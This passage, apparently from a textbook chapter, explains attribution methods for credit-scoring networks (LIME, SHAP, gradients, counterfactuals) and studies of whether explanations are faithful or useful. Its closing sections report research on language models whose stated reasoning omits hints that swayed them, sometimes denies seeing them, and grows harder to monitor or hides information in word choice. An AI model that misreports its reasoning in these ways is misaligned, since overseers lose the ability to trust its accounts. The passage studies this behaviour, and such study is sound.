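LIME could use every possible copy of an application with two facts, but an application with 40 has too many, so LIME draws copies at random, and two runs on the same application can produce different explanations. Suppose LIME drew only ten copies in our two-fact example, with all four kinds equally likely. In about 6% of runs, it would never draw the copy that keeps neither fact, and it would then normally report 0.50 and 0.40 instead of 0.40 and 0.30. Real runs use thousands of copies, which reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. To reproduce an explanation, an auditor therefore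 needs the seed and settings for both LIME and the network.

### Shapley values: dividing the credit

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount by which the total rises when they join, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. When this rule is used to explain a network's score, the inputs are the members and the score is the total.

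The risk is 0.20 when neither of our applicant's facts is known, 0.40 with income alone, 0.30 with debt alone and 0.80 with both. There are two orders:

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Income receives 0.35 and debt 0.25, which add up to the full rise of 0.60. Each gets half of the 0.30 that comes from the interaction. For n inputs, the general formula for the credit of input i is

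φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the whole difference; two inputs that always make the same contribution get the same credit; an input that never changes the score gets none; and if two models' scores are added together, so are the credits. This proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an improvised division, but it doesn't show that an even split of the interaction describes anything that happened inside the network, or that dividing the credit "fairly" among the inputs makes the refusal fair.

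In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea for machine learning as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that a LIME-style fit yields Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in one particular way. SHAP thus removes the arbitrary choice of σ but leaves two other arbitrary choices.

One is the reference case, which in our example is a typical borrower. If the bank instead compared the applicant with someone who had a typical income but the same debts as the applicant, the score would start at 0.30, and the explanation would attribute all of the 0.50 rise to income and none to debt. US lenders face a similar choice when they decide which average to compare an applicant with, and that choice can change the reasons in the letter.

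The other question is what it means for an input to be unknown. A network can't run with a missing input, so the software has to fill in a value. Suppose a network gives a risk of 0.80 to anyone with a low income and 0.20 to everyone else, and never uses the applicant's district. Half of all applicants have low incomes, and they are exactly the applicants who live in the northern district. Before anything is known about an applicant, the average score is 0.50.

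To find the score with only the district known, the software can draw incomes from all applicants. The average score is then still 0.50, so the district gets no credit and income gets the whole 0.30. But half the cases tested this way are high earners in the north, who don't exist. The software can instead draw incomes only from northern applicants. The average then rises to 0.80, and the Shapley formula gives income and district 0.15 each.

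Both answers are correct Shapley values. Drawing from all applicants shows which inputs the network used, which a US lender needs to know when it has to name the factors actually scored. Drawing from northern applicants shows which facts carry information about the score. This information could alert an auditor that the network treats one district much worse, but a letter blaming the applicant's district would be false. If a bank reports SHAP values without naming the method, the reader cannot tell which of these claims it is making.

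Exact calculation requires a score for every combination of inputs, or 1,024 scores for ten inputs and over a trillion for 40. Lundberg and colleagues later found a fast exact method for models made of decision trees. For a neural network, the software usually samples combinations or orders at random, so the result can change from run to run. In our two-fact example, one random order gives income a credit of either 0.20 or 0.50. The average of 100 random orders would typically be within about 0.015 of the true 0.35. That is accurate enough to rank income above debt, but not to reliably rank two inputs whose credits differed by 0.01.

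### Gradients: following the slope

Training a network involves calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. The same procedure can calculate how a slight change in each *input* would affect the score. The result is called a gradient, and a computer can find it for all the inputs at once, even for an image with a million pixels. In 2013, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman used gradients to make saliency maps, in which the brightest pixels are those the network's classification is most sensitive to.

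For our formula, the gradients are

∂f/∂a = 0.20 + 0.30b and ∂f/∂b = 0.10 + 0.30a

At the applicant's position, where a and b are both 1, the gradients are 0.50 for income and 0.40 for debt. They describe how the risk would change if the application changed slightly. They aren't shares of the risk, and they add up to more than the 0.60 rise.

The ranking also depends on the units. One unit of a is 30,000 of income, and one unit of b is 16,000 of debt. An extra 1,000 of income would therefore lower the risk by about 0.017, while paying off 1,000 of debt would lower it by 0.025. Debt matters more per unit of money, even though income matters more when measured by distance from a typical borrower. This problem is less serious for images than for loan applications because pixels share the same scale.

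A gradient can also miss a cause. Suppose a network's risk value rises with each missed payment up to the third and then levels off. For someone with five missed payments, one more or one fewer makes no difference, so the gradient with respect to missed payments is zero. On a saliency map, missed payments would appear irrelevant, even though they were the reason for the refusal.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this. The method starts from a reference case, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual case. It averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that input:

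IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the baseline, and t goes from 0 to 1 along the line. From the typical borrower to the applicant, the gradient for income rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.50, and the gradient for debt rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.40. Both inputs change by 1, so their credits equal their average gradients, 0.35 for income and 0.25 for debt. In the missed-payments example, the line passes through the first three missed payments, where the gradient is not zero, so missed payments receive credit.

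These results match the Shapley values only because the formula is simple. If the interaction were 0.30a²b instead of 0.30ab, the Shapley rule would still split its 0.30 evenly, while integrated gradients would give 0.20 to income and 0.10 to debt. Both divisions add up to the full difference, so the total can't be used to determine which one is right.

The choice of baseline can completely change the explanation. Programmers often set every input to zero because it is convenient. For our applicant, that baseline would be a person with no income and no debts, to whom the formula gives a risk of 0.38. Against this baseline, the applicant's income gets a credit of −0.21 and the debts get 0.63, so the low income that was the main reason for the refusal now counts in the applicant's favour. In images, zero usually means black. A black pixel then gets no credit because it doesn't differ from the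 baseline, even if it is part of the object to be recognised, such as a black cat.

Unlike LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP, simple saliency maps and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline involve no random draws, though their results can still vary slightly because of rounding. Some popular refinements add randomness. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting maps, because single maps tend to look speckled.

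### Counterfactuals: the nearest approval

Credits and slopes leave the applicant to work out what to do. A counterfactual explanation, the kind the CJEU suggested, names a change that would have led to approval. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, proposed a way to calculate such changes with Chris Russell in the same year, 2017. The software searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

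λ × (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the altered application's score is from the target t, and the second measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

Suppose again that the bank refuses anyone with a risk value above 0.75. With the debts unchanged, our formula becomes 0.30 + 0.50a, so a has to fall to 0.90, which means the applicant needs to earn 3,000 more. With the income unchanged, the formula becomes 0.40 + 0.40b, so b has to fall to 0.875, which means paying off 2,000 of debt. Earning 1,500 more and paying off about 1,040 would also work.

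Which of these changes is smallest depends on how they are measured. Paying off 2,000 of debt is the smallest in money, but as a share of the gap between the applicant and a typical borrower, the extra income is a smaller change (10%) than the debt repayment (12.5%). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divided each change by how much that input usually varies between people. This is a reasonable way to compare different units, but it doesn't measure how hard the change would be for a particular person. Someone with savings might pay off the debt tomorrow, while someone on a fixed pension can't raise their income at all.

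The bank therefore has to decide which changes are feasible. An unrestricted search might return a recommendation that the applicant be ten years older. The programmer can prevent that by holding age constant, but other cases are harder. A better-paid job raises income and also resets the length of employment, which the network may count against the applicant. Paying off a debt may use up savings that were keeping the score down. If the software changes one input and leaves the others unchanged, it may recommend a step that doesn't lead to approval when someone takes it.

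The search can also be random. A neural network can approve inputs in many separate regions, and software often starts from random points and moves towards whichever region it finds. The applicant might be advised to earn more after one run and to reduce the debt after another. Both suggestions could be accurate, so this is less troubling than getting different estimates of the same quantity. But if a bank sends only the first result, the option the applicant hears about depends on chance. The bank would do better to run the search several times and offer a few different options, including at least one that this applicant could realistically carry out.

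## Whether the explanations are faithful and help people

LIME, SHAP and the other methods always return an explanation, so the bank needs a way to judge whether it is good. It could apply three standards. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network computed, convincing if people believe it, and useful if it helps someone do a particular task better, such as spotting a wrong decision.

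An explanation can be faithful to the network without convincing the person who receives it or helping them contest the decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan of 10,000 because the network gives a risk score of 0.76, above the bank's cut-off of 0.75. With a loan of 12,000, the network gives 0.74. The bank could faithfully tell the applicant that asking for more money would have led to approval, but hardly anyone would find that convincing, and it wouldn't help the applicant get the refusal overturned. A larger loan shouldn't be safer when everything else is the same, so at least one of the scores must be wrong, but the wrong one may be the 0.74. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue for similar reasons that LIME and counterfactuals can reveal a mistake somewhere near an applicant's case, but don't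 give sufficient grounds for reversing the decision in that case.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. A coloured map laid over a chest scan might improve a diagnosis by drawing the radiologist's attention to a tumour, even if the network ignored that tumour and so the map misrepresents what the network did.

### Maps of a network that has forgotten everything

If an explanation describes a network, it should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the network had learned remained, and compared the map at each step with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the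 labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network. People found these maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

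Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. The sizes of the pixels' credits stayed in a similar order, but their signs became scrambled almost at once. The method's formula explains this, because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a black baseline of 0:

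| | Average gradients | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Random network | −0.4, 0.1, −0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0, −0.3, 0.6 |

A map that shows only the size of each credit highlights the last two pixels in both cases. The viewer sees the object's shape, but that shape comes from the image, not from anything the network learned.

If a method fails these tests, that is a good reason not to use it for finding faults in a network, but a pass is much weaker evidence in the method's favor. A map can change along with the network and still describe it wrongly.

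*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends some of the methods that failed, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. It replaces ordinary photographs with pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, so that the correct map is known in advance. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. This fairly answers the claim that guided backpropagation can never depend on the network, but it doesn't show that the method works on ordinary photographs, where, as the paper accepts, nobody knows the correct map.

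Developers of new methods now run the test on their own work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, introduces an image classifier with built-in maps and reports that randomising the classifier's weights changed the maps a great deal.

### Explainers that disagree, and models built to deceive them

A bank that uses several methods to explain the same loan refusal may get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

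The data scientists cared most about which inputs came top, so Krishna and colleagues measured agreement between two explanations as the share of their top k inputs that they have in common:

feature agreement = (number of shared inputs in the two top-k lists) / k

If LIME and SHAP each list five reasons for a refusal and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts only the shared reasons that have the same rank on both lists, so if income is the only one, the agreement is 0.2. Krishna and colleagues applied such measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

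*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) compared five explanation methods on models of students taking online courses and found that the methods systematically disagreed about the same students. Expert educators thought the explanations would help them act, but disagreed about which ones to trust.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as they did for the two-fact loan formula. But disagreement also lets a bank with five reports send the applicant whichever one suits the bank. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more, though two methods can agree and both be misleading.

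*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone who wants to mislead can also build a biased model that looks harmless in both methods' explanations. A regulator therefore can't clear a lender of discrimination based on the lender's LIME or SHAP reports, and has to examine the decisions themselves. The result doesn't affect an honest bank that wants to understand its own network.

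### What a credit of 0.60 cannot tell an applicant

An applicant who learns that low income added 0.60 to the risk will probably conclude that earning a little more would lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference is unreliable for a large class of attribution methods.

Their theorem applies to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the reference cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, it gives each input the same credit it would give if that input's function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

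Suppose two networks use income and nothing else:

| Income | Risk from network A | Risk from network B |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (typical borrower) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 26,000 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 23,000 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 20,000 (our applicant) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Income is the only input, so a complete method that uses the typical borrower as its reference has to credit income with the whole difference of 0.60 for both networks. With a cut-off of 0.75, an applicant who earned 3,000 more would get the loan from network A, but network B would give the same person a worse score than before. The applicant can't tell from the credit of 0.60 which network they are dealing with.

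Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem is general. Suppose someone uses the credits to judge whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the score. Let the sensitivity be the chance of a right answer that the person can count on for every network where the score rises, and the specificity the same for every network where it falls. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

No rule based on these credits can guarantee a better result than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof constructs pairs of networks like A and B that have the same credit. Any such rule gives the same answer for both networks, so if it is right about one, it is wrong about the other.

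The theorem also applies to whether a network responds to an input at all, so a credit of zero doesn't prove that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite cancer-trial research that concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may have been true, but the values alone couldn't establish it.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the person's value and that some reference cases lie outside the range in question. It also assumes that the family of possible networks is flexible enough to include ones like B, whose graph consists of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but a bank can build its network so that predicted risk never rises with income. This rules out network B, and applicants then know that earning more can't count against them.

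The theorem covers only the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments to see how often the methods fail in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each input, they compared the conclusion drawn from the credit a method assigned with what happened when they changed the input and reran the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables. On images, every method was close to guessing, although testing individual pixels is harsh because people don't read these maps one pixel at a time.

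The theorem leaves several approaches open:

- In a linear model, all these methods recover the effect of a change exactly.
- A gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes.
- Anyone who can run the network can test a change directly. By Bilodeau and colleagues' calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a fairly smooth network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a response. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

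Our applicant's question about earning 3,000 more takes only a single run.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests giving credit to groups of inputs. It proves that credits for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and it proves a positive result for groups. For instance, a bank could report how much a person's whole payment history contributed to a decision, instead of dividing that contribution among a dozen overlapping figures.

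### Equally accurate networks with opposite maps

Loncour and colleagues found that retraining a text classifier can change which words its explanations emphasise. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli found in *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) that the whole explanation map can reverse in image models.

One study examined vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch, plus one extra list from which a classifier normally computes its answer. A popular way to explain these networks is to apply the classifier to each patch's list as well. If the image shows an elephant, people expect the patches on the elephant to score higher for "elephant" than the background patches.

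In 19 of the 25 classifiers tested, the object scored higher than the background in more than two-thirds of the images. In four others, it did so in fewer than 15% of images, and in one of those, DeiT-S/16, in only 1.4%. Almost all the classifiers still named the object correctly more than 88% of the time. All 26 models trained to match images with captions also produced mostly reversed maps, in which the background scored higher than the object.

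To find out why, the researchers trained small networks on artificial images in which they had placed the object themselves, using 147 set-ups with three random seeds each. In one set-up, one seed led to reversed maps, another to normal maps, and the third to maps that didn't separate the object from the background, although the networks had learned their task about equally well. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a toy network can have different sets of weights that give exactly the same outputs but opposite maps. Training that scores only the outputs therefore doesn't favor the weights whose maps people can read.

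The study covers only one explanation method, and its evidence about seeds comes from small models and artificial data, so it doesn't show that SHAP values or gradients reverse in the same way. But a hospital that has checked such maps on one network can't assume they mean the same thing after the supplier retrains it. Someone has to check them again, using images in which the object's position is known.

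### Do people make better decisions?

A bank employee could read a faithful explanation and still make the same mistakes. In an early experiment cited by Krishna and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

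Accepting more advice can raise accuracy without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and an employee follows 70% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. The employee gets 66 decisions right, 56 by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice. If explanations raise both rates by ten percentage points, the employee gets 64 + 8 = 72 right, but catches only 8 of the network's 20 errors instead of 10. Catching those errors is the main reason for having an employee there.

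In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the gain came from accepting good advice. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model also increased people's reliance on predictions, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

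The best overall estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies. People who got an AI system's prediction with an explanation did better than people who got no help by 0.52 standard deviations, so the average person with both would rank at about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. Most of this benefit came from the prediction, since people who also got an explanation did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got the prediction alone, which is about the 54th percentile of that group.

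Even 0.09 may be too high, because the advantage was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with the lowest. The advantage did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag counted only correct answers in classification tasks, so the analysis doesn't show whether explanations help people learn, save time or challenge a decision.

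An average this small can hide real successes and failures. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify the answer. Someone with the written report may be able to do that, but a bank employee can't look up whether an applicant will repay. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages to measure what each contributes, and likewise concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

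Reviews of medical research seem to conflict. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and made it worse in 2. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. However, many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received the whole system, predictions included. In one, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included saliency maps, but the prediction alone might have produced most of that gain. The same review found that explanations raised doctors' trust in 24 of 33 assessments, which is good only if the advice is reliable.

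Explanations may work when people also find out whether the AI's advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When they got both, it did 0.3 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people the correct answers in any of their conditions, and none varied this experimentally, so something else about those studies might explain the difference.

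A bank would find it hard to give its employees such feedback. They may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. They never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so they can't tell when they were wrong to follow the network's advice to refuse someone.

### Explanations as leads to check

Defenders of explanation methods reply that many of these tests are based on a vague question. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes first specifying the decision, the available information and the value of each outcome. Researchers can then calculate how much an ideal user could gain from an explanation and compare that with what real people gain. If the ideal user gains nothing, the explanation contains no useful information for that task. If the ideal user gains a lot but real people don't, the organization using the system should look at its training or screen design.

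The paper re-analyses two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and in the other they judged whether a product review was positive. Ideal use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in the first task and 15% in the second, compared with having the prediction alone. All three kinds of explanation tested on the hotel reviews improved people's decisions. Explanations can therefore be worthwhile in a well-chosen task even if their average benefit across many studies is low.

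These methods may be best suited to debugging, which produced some of the clearest successes in DARPA's programme, such as the detection of sabotaged networks. Engineers, unlike applicants and bank employees, can also test what an explanation suggests, so even explanations that are often wrong can be useful to them if each suggestion is quick to check. If a map highlights a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, an engineer can cover the watermark and run the network again. If the diagnosis changes, the network was relying on the watermark, even if the method that produced the map is unreliable in general.

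This defence works only for faults that an explanation points to. If the method gives the watermark no credit, the engineer has no reason to cover it, and the fault may go unnoticed until the hospital changes its watermark.

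## Explaining large language models

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that reads the whole application and writes a 300-word refusal letter. LIME, SHAP and gradients explain a single number, but a letter of that length takes about 400 predictions, each based partly on the tokens before it. A feature attribution for the last sentence might attribute most of the prediction to the letter's first sentence, which would be accurate but wouldn't help the applicant. It is also unclear which number to explain. The bank could pick the probability of the word "refuse", but the letter might use "decline" or "unable to offer" for the same decision.

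Agents are even harder to explain. If an agent opens the wrong person's credit file at step 3 and refuses the loan at step 20, an attribution for the refusal would correctly point to the large debts in the file but wouldn't show that they belong to somebody else. Raza and colleagues found significant gaps in research on interpreting tool use, memory and groups of agents.

Researchers have also looked for explanations in the reasoning that a language model writes out and in traces of its internal computation.

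### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasoning

Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. Anyone can read it, and it can cover a whole task, but researchers cannot directly compare it with the network's computation. Instead, they add a detail to a question that may influence the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions that detail.

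*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and gave them to two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer.

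Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the suggested one. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted this rate poorly.

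Young also judged the same cases with a keyword search, backed up by a panel of three other models, and got quite different results:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
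| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor's belief, so reasoning that mentions the professor but then gives unrelated grounds for the same answer can pass the search and fail Claude Sonnet 4's assessment. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the hosted model.

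Another weakness of the design is that Young ran each question only once without a hint, and hosted models can vary even at temperature 0. Suppose a simple rerun would change 6% of answers (an invented figure), a third of them to the suggested option. That would produce about 120 false signs of influence for each hint, compared with the 650 cases Young counted for the earlier-conversation hint. In those 120 cases, reasoning that left out the hint would be faithful.

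The most important result for our applicant is that keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who received only the final letter would usually miss the hint's influence, even when the model had mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible, because any short account leaves something out, and a hint may only decide between two answers that the reasoning weighs correctly. The objection doesn't apply to the cases described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), in which models used a hint but denied seeing one. It also doesn't apply to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025),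 which found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were more faithful on these questions, but not entirely.

How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, a bank's model might be least likely to mention an influence that looks unremarkable, such as an address.

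### The newest models

Hint experiments mainly detect reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already reached. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways reasoning can be unfaithful. Writing more tokens gives the network more steps of computation, which may have little to do with what the words mean. The network may also encode information in its exact choice of words, where a reader can't see it. Researchers test for the first by altering steps and checking whether the answer changes, and for the second by rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of the companies reported a full set of these tests.

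The companies' reports contain some warnings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning the model's reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it was substantially better than two earlier models at controlling what its reasoning contained. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than the company's past models, though Argon's reasoning was still legible and it was no better at controlling that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

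A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily disguise it. A more basic problem for explainability is that models are increasingly able to work without written steps. If a model can reach the same answer without writing the steps, they are weaker evidence of how it got there.

### Different reasons for the same refusal

Sampling affects the reasons as well as the answer. *Position* (2026) describes the process as two draws. The model samples some reasoning c from the prompt p, then samples an answer a from the prompt and the reasoning together. The overall chance of an answer is therefore

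P(a | p) = Σ P(c | p) × P(a | p, c)

where the sum covers every possible piece of reasoning. Suppose the bank's language model begins with the applicant's missed payment in 60% of runs and refuses in 95% of those. In the other 40%, it begins with the debts and refuses in 90%. It then refuses 93% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90). About 61% of the refusals blame the missed payment and 39% blame the debts, so two refusals have a 47% chance of giving different reasons.

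Each reason could be faithful to its own run and still be poor advice. If the applicant had never missed the payment, every run might begin with the debts, and the refusal rate would fall only from 93% to 90%. *Position* describes a faithfulness test that changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. The missed-payment letter would fail this test even if the missed payment did lead to the refusal in that run. The test is more useful to the applicant than to someone reconstructing what happened, because it measures whether the stated reason predicts the model's next decision.

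If a bank employee asks a large language model why it refused a loan a week earlier, the model generates a new explanation, which may give a different reason from the original. The bank should therefore keep the reasoning from the run that produced the decision.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Researchers who look inside a language model first have to deal with superposition, the apparent overlap of many features in the same units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It converts a layer's values, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, a, and then tries to rebuild the original values from that list. In one common version, training minimises

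‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most of the list is zero for any given token. Applied to the toy network that stored five features in two numbers, a successful sparse autoencoder would turn the two numbers back into five. Researchers then give each feature a label by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts with percent signs.

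A list of active features doesn't show how they produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which connect the features. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate parts of the network, then substitute it for those parts to create a replacement model made of features. For one prompt and one output token, software draws an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the weight between the two features. The software then removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, and people group the remaining features by meaning.

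*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This experiment is better evidence than the graph alone, because it tests the original model instead of its replacement.

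### How the model added 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths running in parallel:

- The approximate path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- The exact path combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. When the researchers asked how it had got that answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the graph showed no sign of it, only the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process.

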